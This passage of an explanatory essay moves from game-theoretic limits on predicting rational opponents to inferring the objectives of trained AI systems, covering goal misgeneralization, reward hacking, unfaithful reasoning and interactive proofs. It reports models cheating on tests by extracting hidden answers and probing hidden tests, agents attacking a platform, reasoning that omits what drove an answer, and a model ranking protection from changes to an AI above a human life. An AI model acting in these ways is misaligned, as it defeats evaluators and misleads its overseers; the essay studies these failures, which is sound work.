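| **A shows heads** | B buys A an ice cream | A buys B a Coke |
| **A shows tails** | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milk shake |

A still wants the coins to match and B still wants them to differ, but neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

Suppose both care only about today's prize. For ten days B has alternated between tails and heads, so A expects tails on day 11 and shows tails. If B predicts A well, she shows heads, and A's prediction is wrong. Any other pair of confident predictions also fails, because one player wants to match and the other doesn't. They can both predict well only if at least one of them randomises.

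A rational player randomises only if both choices are worth exactly the same to them. A draft of Foster and Young's paper writes out the condition for a day when B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127. With *u* for the value B puts on each outcome, it is:

0.127 × u(buy ice cream) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink Coke) + 0.873 × u(buy milk shake)

If B pays 1 for either prize and values the chips at 1, she is indifferent between heads and tails only when she values the Coke at 1,619/127, or about 12.75. If she values it slightly more, she will show tails for certain, and if she values it slightly less, she will show heads.

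Ten days of play can go in 4¹⁰ ways, or about a million, so B's prediction for day 11 can take at most that many values, given the beliefs she started with. Her tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the chance that they exactly balance the equation for any of those predictions is zero. The same is true of A's tastes and of every other day. So every day at least one of them predicts badly, and they never play close to an equilibrium.

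### What the theorem assumes

James Jordan had already used this argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. Patient players are harder to deal with, because they have more ways to learn and may respond to each other in predictable patterns. Foster and Young's theorem covers them too, under these conditions:

- Two players repeat a zero-sum game endlessly, and every equilibrium of that game uses all the available moves.
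- Before the first round, chance adds a small amount, between −λ/2 and λ/2, to each payoff. Both players know how chance draws these amounts, but each sees only their own.
- Both players are perfectly rational and value future payoffs less than present ones.
- They see every past move and learn about each other only from those moves.

A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their forecasts shrinks to zero:

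[(f₁ − a₁)² + … + (f_T − a_T)²] / T → 0

Here f is the probability the player gave to a move in each round, a is the probability with which the opponent intended to play it, and T is the number of rounds. A player can make some mistakes and still count as having learned, for example by being badly wrong only in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. But a player who says 50% in one round out of ten when the opponent is certain to show heads doesn't count as having learned, because the average error stays at 0.025 or more.

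If λ is small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with certainty, at least one player never learns to predict and play doesn't settle near a Nash equilibrium. The result holds whatever beliefs the players start with and however they learn. For patient players, though, it guarantees bad predictions only in a fraction of rounds that doesn't shrink to zero.

The theorem concerns two equally rational players, so it doesn't show that a much stronger player will fail to predict a weaker one. It may be that only the weaker player never learns to predict the other. An unlimited player can learn to predict a 50-state automaton, as shown earlier, because the automaton can't keep adapting to what its opponent expects. One of the theorem's conditions would also fail if the stronger player already knew the weaker player's tastes.

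Foster and Young point out that the difficulty is with the players' predictions of each other, and that an observer may still see regularities in their average behaviour. In a learning method called fictitious play, each player assumes the other will keep showing heads as often as in the past, and plays the best reply. In ordinary matching pennies, each player's long-run share of heads then approaches one half, even though a player may be certain to show a particular side on any given day. An outside forecaster could therefore predict the averages correctly while the players kept misjudging each other's next move.

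The players also have a safe strategy that requires no prediction. If λ is 0.1, a player who tosses a fair coin every round has an expected payoff of at least −0.05 per round, whatever the opponent's preferences are. The perfectly rational players in the theorem abandon this strategy whenever they think another choice would earn even slightly more.

### When players can learn to predict

Eight years earlier, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) had reached a more hopeful result in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. They studied players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them by Bayes' rule. If those beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy, the players will eventually predict each other accurately. Since they also choose the best replies to their predictions, their play approaches an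 equilibrium.

A player can learn an opponent's true strategy even after giving it a very small initial probability. Suppose a player is 99% sure that the opponent tosses a fair coin, and gives a 1% chance to the opponent repeating "heads, heads, tails" forever. If the opponent is repeating this pattern, each round doubles the odds in favour of the pattern. The odds start at 1 to 99, reach 128 to 99 after seven rounds and pass 10,000 to 1 after twenty. If the player had initially given the pattern zero probability, it would have stayed at zero however many rounds matched it.

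The economist John Nachbar replied that the condition is hard to meet, as the prize game shows. Suppose A and B each believe that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability, and update this belief every day. The belief hardly ever leaves them exactly indifferent between heads and tails, so each shows one side for certain and switches as the evidence changes. Both are therefore wrong to believe that the other chooses at random with a fixed probability.

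A player can't avoid this just by considering every possible strategy. Nachbar's 1996 version of the paper gives a short proof that no forecasting rule works against all opponents. If the opponent shows heads whenever the forecast chance of heads is 50% or less, and tails otherwise, the forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points in every round.

The main argument in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) doesn't depend on uncertainty about payoffs. In matching pennies, any definite plan loses every round to some opposing plan, although a coin toss would average 0. A player who thinks a plan is optimal must therefore be confident that the opponent isn't using the plan that beats it. But the winning plan can be just as simple as the losing one, with heads and tails swapped. If both players take all simple plans seriously, neither can find a best reply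 among them. Nachbar describes the result as each player choosing a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played.

Nachbar claimed only that failure to learn can't be ruled out, not that it is likely. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) narrowed the problem further. Nachbar required players to be able to predict every plan in a broad set, including an "evil twin" that ruins the other player's plan. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails and get something only if their choices differ. An evil twin that matches the other player's heads forever leaves both with nothing, so no sensible opponent would play that way. Norman showed that players can learn in many coordination games if they only have to predict opponents who play well. In matching pennies, the evil twin gains from the other player's losses, so the difficulty remains.

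Players who do not optimise exactly may escape the impossibility results. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* describes players who hold a hypothesis about their opponent, test it against recent moves and replace it if it fails. Their strategies are only nearly the best replies, so they can randomise between choices that are almost equally good. The impossibility results therefore apply most strongly to perfectly rational opponents in games like matching pennies, and few real opponents are perfectly rational.

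### A small doubt that keeps players cooperating

Uncertainty about objectives can also change what rational players do. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known final round, backward induction implies that rational players always defect. In 1982 the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a small doubt about one player can keep both cooperating for most of a long match.

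Suppose two players get 3 each when both cooperate and 1 each when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. (With Aumann's payoffs, they would do better by taking turns to defect than by both cooperating.) The match lasts 100 rounds. The weaker player thinks there is a small chance *p* that the stronger player plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Suppose the stronger player otherwise always defects.

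| Weaker player's plan | Total against tit for tat | Total against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 103 | 100 |
| Cooperate until the other defects, then always defect | 300 | 99 |

Trying to cooperate gains 197 points if the stronger player is playing tit for tat and loses 1 if it isn't, so it is worthwhile when *p*, the probability that the player is playing tit for tat, is more than 1 in 198. In a match of only ten rounds, *p* would have to be more than 1 in 18.

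A stronger player who only wants points has a reason to imitate tit for tat. If it defects in the first round, it reveals that it isn't playing tit for tat and totals 103. If it can keep the weaker player cooperating to the end and defect only in the last round, it totals 301. The weaker player expects a betrayal at some point, so cooperation breaks down near the end. Kreps and his colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection has a limit that depends on how uncertain the weaker player is about the stronger player's objective, but not on the length of the match.

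The two kinds of stronger player make the same moves for most of such a match, so a forecaster would learn very little from ninety rounds of cooperation about which kind was playing. The difference might still matter a great deal in round 100.

### How the e-mail game can go either way

Even when both players know the payoffs, doubts about what the other knows can matter. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) explain this in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, using Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game. Two allies each decide whether to attack. If both attack, each gets θ. If only one attacks, that player gets θ − 1. A player who holds back always gets 0. When it is common knowledge that θ is 0.4, attacking together and holding back together are both equilibria.

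Now suppose that θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4, and only the stronger player sees which. If θ is 0.4, the stronger player's computer sends a message to the weaker player's computer, which replies automatically, and so on. Each message has a 50% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

1. If θ is −0.4, attacking always loses, so the stronger player holds back.
2. A weaker player who gets no message thinks there is a 2/3 chance that θ is −0.4, and also holds back.
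3. A stronger player who sent one message and got no reply thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the message never arrived. Attacking would earn at most 1/3 × 0.4 − 2/3 × 0.6, or about −0.27, so it holds back.
4. The same reasoning applies after every further message.

Even after a hundred messages, neither player attacks. Both know that θ is 0.4, each knows that the other knows it, and so on through about a hundred levels, but it never becomes common knowledge.

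If the other possible value is 1.2 instead of −0.4, the result reverses. A stronger player who sees 1.2 attacks whatever the ally does. A weaker player who gets no message thinks the stronger player probably saw 1.2, so it attacks too, and the same chain of reasoning leads both to attack after any number of messages. Both players attack in this case and neither does in the other, but a forecaster who checked the first hundred levels of the players' knowledge would find the two cases the same.

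Weinstein and Yildiz proved that a slight change in beliefs can make any rationalizable action in a finite game the only rationalizable one. The proof assumes that, for each action, the players can't completely exclude payoffs that would make it the best choice whatever the others did. In Chicken, all four results are rationalizable, so some small change in beliefs would support each of them. If a game has only one rationalizable result to begin with, as a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma does, slight changes make no difference. In *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games*, Weinstein and Yildiz extended the argument to repeated games, where any average payoffs the folk theorem allows can become the only prediction.

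### Do such small doubts matter in practice?

Critics doubt that these changes in belief are small. In both versions of the e-mail game, θ had only an even chance of being 0.4 at the start, and when it is 0.4, the first ten messages all arrive in only one case in 1,024. As Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge, Kajii and Morris (1997) required the assumed payoffs to be very likely from the beginning. Under that condition, a small doubt can still make both allies hold back, but it can't make them attack. Weinstein and Yildiz answer that in many real situations there are only the players' current beliefs, with no agreed starting point for calculating such a chance.

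The condition on payoffs is also demanding. In Chicken, it requires players to take seriously, at some level of belief, the possibility that the other driver would rather crash than swerve. In *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, Penta (2013) calls it an "unnecessarily demanding robustness test" in many settings, because some facts about payoffs may be common knowledge.

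Relaxing only the assumptions that are in doubt can even sharpen a forecast. In *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, Wang (2026) studies players who are unsure whether their opponent will see their move before choosing. If it is common knowledge that one player can't move second, the remaining prediction is the outcome that player would have chosen by committing first. In Chicken, if the stronger player is known to be unable to move second, the forecast is that it drives straight and the weaker player swerves.

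The e-mail argument also needs another step of reasoning for every message, and few people would follow it through a hundred steps. *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2018) showed that more precise predictions can survive small changes in belief once players suspect that others may have limited reasoning ability.

The examples from 1982 and 2007 are therefore best used as warnings that a forecast can depend on a doubt nobody had written down. A forecaster can't learn from them which doubt the players have.

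### Putting a number on the objective

A forecaster who can't settle what the stronger player wants can include the uncertainty in the forecast. Let *q* be the chance that the objective is the one assumed, *s* the chance of result R if it is, and *r* the chance of R if it isn't. Then:

P(R) = qs + (1 − q)r

Suppose R is a win for a champion who may have taken a bribe to lose, and the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the champion took it. If the champion wins 80% of the time when trying to win (*s* = 0.8) and 30% of the time when trying to lose (*r* = 0.3), the chance of a win is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. For a stronger player with the same chance of having been bribed, who wins 99% of the time when trying to win and 1% when trying to lose, the chance of a win falls to 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.50.

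| Chance that the player is trying to win (*q*) | P(win), weaker champion | P(win), stronger champion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The extra strength makes a win more likely only if *q* is above about 0.6. For a player who could bring about whatever result they wanted, *s* would be 1 and *r* would be 0, so P(R) would equal *q*. Errors in *q* also affect the forecast more when the player is strong. Overestimating *q* by 0.1 raises the forecast by 0.05 for the first champion and by almost 0.1 for the second.

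Strength lowers *r* only when the other objective conflicts with R and the player has enough control to prevent R. A better player who has been bribed to lose can do so more reliably and more convincingly. A champion who cares only about playing beautiful attacks may still win most games, and more of them with more skill, so *r* rises. If the stronger player has only a king left, it can't win regardless of its objective, so *s* and *r* are both 0. In the small game worked through earlier, Row's skill and objective made no difference to its average as long as Column played its optimal mix.

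The forecaster usually considers several other objectives, and *r* is the average chance of a win across them, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a player who isn't trying to win is equally likely to have been bribed, and win 1% of the time, or to simply like attacking, and win 95% of the time. Then *r* is 0.48. With *q* at 0.5 and *s* at 0.99, the chance of a win is about 0.74, compared with 0.50 if a bribe were the only alternative.

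Results can also change *q*. After the player gets result R, Bayes' rule gives

new q = qs / (qs + (1 − q)r)

If *q* starts at 0.5, one win raises it to 0.73 for the weaker champion and to 0.99 for the stronger one, because a strong player who wanted to lose would hardly ever win. This update is valid only if the player had the same reason to lose in that game as in the game being forecast. A champion bribed to lose only the final would have tried to win all the earlier rounds. In those rounds *r* equals *s*, so winning them leaves *q* unchanged.

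### What the weaker player can still rely on

The weaker player's security level doesn't depend on *q*, because it holds whatever the opponent does. In Chicken, a weaker player who swerves gets at least 2, even against an opponent who wants to crash. This guarantee still requires a complete list of the opponent's moves and a safe strategy that the weaker player can find.

To do better than this, the weaker player may need to know the probability *q* that the stronger player has the payoffs in the table. Suppose the weaker player can lock its wheel first, in full view. A stronger player with those payoffs will then swerve, and any other will drive straight regardless. Locking the wheel yields 7*q* on average, while swerving guarantees at least 2, so the weaker player should swerve instead of locking its wheel if *q* is below 2/7.

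## Checking what a learned system is aiming at

Anyone can read a chess engine's objective in its program, whereas a champion who has taken a bribe can keep it secret. The code scores each finished game, searches ahead, and picks a move estimated to lead to a good score. Leela's estimates come from a trained network and may be wrong, but the instructions that score a win above a loss are still ordinary lines of code. If somebody reversed the sign of the score so that the engine played to lose, a programmer could find the change.

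A language model has no such line. Its program combines the input with billions of stored numbers, called weights, to produce the next word. The same program could run a helpful model or a harmful one, depending on the weights. Training adjusted the weights little by little, and nobody chose any of them to represent a goal, so a forecaster has to infer the objective from how the system was trained and what it does.

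### How the goal can change along the way

The designers start with something they want and turn it into a reward, a number that goes up when the system does well. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, and the system then applies that behaviour in new situations. The goal can change at each of these steps.

The reward may not match what the designers wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which a program got a high score by crashing round in circles without finishing the course. With language models, the reward often depends on what people think of an answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how such systems fail, warns that this may favor answers that look correct over finished work.

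People's ratings can also depend on things that shouldn't matter. In a small survey reported in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), participants rated pairs of prompts that meant the same thing but used different words. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale, though the survey used only two pairs and only one of the shifts was statistically significant.

Even a perfect reward doesn't determine what the system learns, because several habits may earn it equally well. The difference between them shows only when the situation changes from the one in training.

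### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They call it "goal misgeneralization" when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

Their main example was CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent (the program that plays) starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. The game generates many different levels, so memorising a few routes doesn't work.

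Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

An agent that always runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so counting coins can mislead. In a later repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

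The CoastRunners program scored well on the wrong reward. The CoinRun agents were trained on the right reward but scored badly on it once the coin moved. Until then, they did as well as agents that were trying to reach the coin. In the earlier calculation, *s* and *r* were equal on every training level, so no amount of success on those levels could change *q*.

Sometimes the right goal is itself unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way. The training reward left open whether colour or shape mattered, because the target had always been both yellow and a line.

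An agent can also end up pursuing something that used to be a means to its goal. In a third game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

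### Language models that learned the wrong thing

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the closest recent counterpart to CoinRun, trained language models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The reward was right for every training question, but the models learned to choose answers by their position instead of their correctness. Their behaviour also shifted on data they had never trained on.

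Other work has found effects that spread much further. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned (trained a little more) on a narrow set of examples then behaves badly on unrelated subjects. According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), these examples have included harmful advice, reward hacking and even unpopular aesthetic tastes. The paper also cites a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

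These results are only loosely comparable with CoinRun, because training a model on harmful advice does not give it a correct reward, so the surprise is how far the effect spreads. But a forecaster faces a similar difficulty, because the training examples alone wouldn't have shown what the model would do elsewhere.

Many language models write out their reasoning, which CoinRun agents can't do, so the forecaster can check that too. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* cites a study by Young (2026) that gave models misleading hints on test questions. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint but its answer didn't, while in 0.5% only the answer did.

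So we can learn more from a model's reasoning than from its answer alone, but the reasoning can still omit what influenced the answer. The same paper describes a 2023 experiment in which the answer to every worked example in the prompt was A. The models argued for A without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described its main difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Even when a player behaves optimally, many rewards can explain its behaviour. For example, if every result earned zero, all behaviour would be equally good, so a reward of zero everywhere fits any player. They suggested choosing a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This is a sensible rule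 of thumb, but it doesn't prove that the chosen reward is the true one.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much remains unknown about a system's reward. Even if the forecaster knows every optimal action in every situation, any reward that makes exactly those actions optimal will fit, regardless of how good it makes them or how bad it makes the others.

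Often this does no harm. If the forecaster only wants to predict optimal play in the same environment, all of these rewards give the same forecast. They may give different forecasts if the environment changes.

Suppose a system can either enter a building or stay outside. Staying is worth 0. Entering leads to a red room or a blue room, each half the time, and the system always enters. Here are two rewards that explain this:

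| | Red room | Blue room | Average for entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First reward** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Second reward** | 10 | −8 | 1 |

Watching the system enter this building, however many times, would not show which reward is correct. If somebody locks the red room, so that entering always leads to the blue one, a system with the first reward will still enter and get 1. A system with the second will stay outside, because entering would lower its reward by 8.

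Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Wherever an action has different effects in the new environment, a reward inferred in the old one could give that action almost any value. This applies to many kinds of evidence about rewards, but it assumes that the reward can vary with where an action leads, as it does in the example.

Watching the system in more than one environment can help. In a building where entering leads to the blue room 90% of the time, the first reward still gives an average of 1, but the second gives 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 8 = −6.2. One visit by an optimal player would show which reward it is pursuing. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that, for players who choose partly at random in a known way, observing the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting the future, can resolve the ambiguity.

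### Telling a goal from a mistake

Real players make mistakes, so the forecaster has to infer two things at once. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "planner" for whatever turns a reward into actions, including any biases and blunders. If the system always enters the building, all of these combinations fit:

| Planner | Reward for entering | Reward for staying |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
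| Picks the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| Enters whatever the reward is | 0 | 0 |

Random mistakes cause the same trouble. Suppose the system enters 90% of the time. A common assumption is that

P(enter) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

Here *d* is how much more entering is worth than staying, and β measures how reliably the system picks the better action. For the probability to be 90%, βd must equal ln 9, or about 2.2. The observations fix only this product. Entering could be worth 2.2 more with β equal to 1, or 1 more with β equal to 2.2. It could also be worth 2.2 less with β equal to −1, in which case the system tends to pick the worse action.

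Observing the system in more environments can't rule out the reversed explanation, because a system with both signs reversed behaves the same way everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations can't rule it out either. Two extra minus signs add hardly anything to a description, and "enters whatever the reward is" may be simpler than the truth. This part of their argument is only semi-formal, since what counts as simple depends on the language of the description.

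The forecaster therefore has to assume something about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share assumptions of this kind. We assume that a grandmaster isn't looking for the worst move on the board, and we are nearly always right. Experience with people gives us less reason to trust such assumptions when the planner is a trained network.

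The reversed explanation predicts exactly the same behaviour as the ordinary one as long as the system stays the same, so a forecaster needs to distinguish them only if the system might improve. A system that values entering and gets this right 90% of the time will enter more often as it makes fewer mistakes, while one that values staying and usually gets this wrong will enter less often.

### Is there one objective to find?

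All of this assumes that the system has a single objective, which may not be true even of the CoinRun agent. One part of the agent chose the moves, and another, called the critic, estimated how much reward would follow from each position. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the coin did not noticeably affect them.

Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on levels with an end wall that it could walk through. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept going to the right. Someone who had examined only the agent's critic would have expected it to stop at the wall.

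Evidence for a single set of preferences in language models comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen to make this formula fit the answers as well as possible:

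P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the difference in utility into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If the difference between them equals the square root, it picks the one with the higher average 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would have produced cycles in a quarter of triples. The largest models' answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, were also far from random, matching these preferences over 60% of the time.

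Mazeika and colleagues also predicted the utilities from activity inside the networks, more accurately in larger models. Of these studies, theirs came closest to reading a language model's objective directly. But they trained the predictor on the model's answers to the same sort of question, so its accuracy doesn't show what the model would do in a different setting.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared the answers with those given outside any task. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But 61% of the outcomes moved up or down significantly between at least one pair of settings.

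The trade-offs changed more, with the exchange rate for the median pair of outcomes 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another. A model that treated one outcome as worth ten of another in a news article might treat it as worth 25 in a Reddit post. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did this for two regions in a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

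Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held under translation and rewording, and Trhlik and colleagues agree that ordinary rewording matters less than the task. In a separate test of how one model ranked countries, rewording the question significantly changed 10% of the comparisons, while changing the task changed 37%.

Wording can matter much more in some cases. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave several models two logically equivalent versions of a choice. The models chose option B in 4.3% of 1,640 responses to one version and 68.8% of 1,640 responses to the other. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that the prompt could bring out or suppress preferences among numbers, names and cities. Prompts with decisive or judgmental words brought out stronger preferences than prompts about taste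 or psychology.

Comparisons between models may be more stable than the figures for each model. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested eight models on 18 dilemmas in two languages. The probability of a given choice moved by about 0.20 on average, but Opus and Haiku, two of Anthropic's models, kept their order.

Stated preferences are also of little use for forecasting unless they affect actions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites work by Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' measured preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused. The same preferences had mixed effects or none on how well the models performed tasks.

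Large models seem to have a broad order of preferences that holds across settings, though the details vary. A forecaster can safely expect such a model to rank a cure for Alzheimer's disease above a nuclear war, but can't assume that an exchange rate measured in one setting will hold in another. Trhlik and colleagues left open whether the model's choices changed because its preferences had changed or only because its guess about what the user expected had.

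### The case for relying on training

Some of the same experiments suggest that training can make a system's aims predictable enough. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels placed it randomly. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent learned to pursue coins anywhere. The paper *CoinRun* reports a method that corrected the agent's goal after the coin moved, without giving the agent any reward in the new levels.

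Developers can change language models' preferences too. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced the model's political bias, and the change carried over to new scenarios. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that deliberately bringing out an unwanted trait during training can suppress it afterwards.

Some patterns also hold across models. The preferences that Mazeika and colleagues measured became more alike as models got larger, perhaps because the models learned from overlapping data. Larger models were also more opposed to gaining power by force, but less willing to have their values changed. Context shifted preferences in the same direction in all five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested. They ranked poorer countries higher when writing a video script and richer countries higher when they had no task. If such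 patterns last, a forecaster could learn something about a new model from older ones.

This evidence is encouraging, but the experimenters who corrected CoinRun already knew what had gone wrong. Someone who had never thought about the coin's position wouldn't have known to vary it. Variety also doesn't always work quickly. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within one corner and gradually enlarged the area. The agent kept relying on the location until the area was quite large.

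A language model's training data contain far more regularities than one coin, and nobody has a list of them. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, checking a model's work step by step helps with mathematics, but there is no evidence that it can detect a system pursuing the wrong objective through a long task. A small difference in objective could affect many actions before anyone noticed.

Training is therefore good evidence about a system's aims in the kinds of situation its designers thought to vary, but much weaker evidence about its aims in a situation where two goals require different actions for the first time.

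### When the tester and the model have different goals

A wrong assumption about a system's objective can also spoil a measurement of its strength. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. The estimate depends on what METR does with such attempts:

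| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three cases. A time horizon measures how good a model is at a task only if the model is trying to do the task as the tester meant it. Chess ratings depend on a similar assumption, that both players are trying to win with legal moves.

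A forecaster should count successful cheating when predicting whether GPT-5.6 Sol will pass an automatic test, but not when predicting whether it will do the work by permitted means. The 11.3-hour figure, which doesn't count cheating as success, may still understate the model's ability, because the model might have completed some tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated on them.

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones. It also thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in one set of tests may not hold elsewhere.

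METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. A clean record is therefore hard to interpret, like ninety rounds of cooperation from a player who may defect in the last round. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

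In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seemed to do so mainly to understand how their test was scored, not to steal the answers.

METR wants outside investigators to have much more access so that they can find out where such behaviour comes from. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR would also like them to remove parts of the training data and see how the behaviour changes. Langosco and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind. They varied how often the coin appeared in a random place during training, and measured how often the agents still ran past it in the test levels.

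## Setting rules that fix the result whatever the moves

A weaker party that can write the rules, unlike the forecasters discussed so far, may do better by choosing a game whose result it can know in advance. The small zero-sum game partly worked this way, because Column's optimal mix fixed Row's average whatever Row did. Computer scientists design interactive proofs to have this property. In an interactive proof, a weak but trusted verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Under the rules, the prover can get a false claim accepted only by very unlikely luck.

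### Telling two graphs apart

A graph here is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same, or isomorphic, if renaming the dots of one turns it into the other. Anyone who knows the right renaming can prove two graphs are the same by showing it. Proving they differ looks much harder, since 50 dots can be renamed in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways.

Suppose the prover claims that two graphs differ. The verifier can test this without searching through the renamings:

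1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It renames the dots at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover says which graph the verifier started from.
4. They repeat this 20 times, and the verifier accepts the claim only if the prover is right every time.

If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can compare the shuffled graph with both originals and always answer correctly. If they are really the same, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either. Any prover, however powerful, then guesses right half the time, so its chance of passing 20 rounds is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

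The verifier doesn't need to know how the prover finds its answers, but it must keep the coin secret. A prover that could read the verifier's memory would pass every time. Reading the memory, like Row's third action in matching pennies, is a move missing from the list of possible moves.

### Soundness and completeness

An interactive proof has two separate guarantees.

- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it, except with a small probability.
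- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, a prover that follows the instructions will get the verifier to accept it, at least with high probability.

Soundness holds against every prover, whatever its goal, like the ceiling in von Neumann's theorem, but completeness needs a prover that cooperates. A prover that wanted to hide the difference between two graphs could give wrong answers. Twenty correct answers are therefore strong evidence that the graphs differ, but after a wrong answer the verifier can't tell whether the graphs are the same or the prover was unable or unwilling to help.

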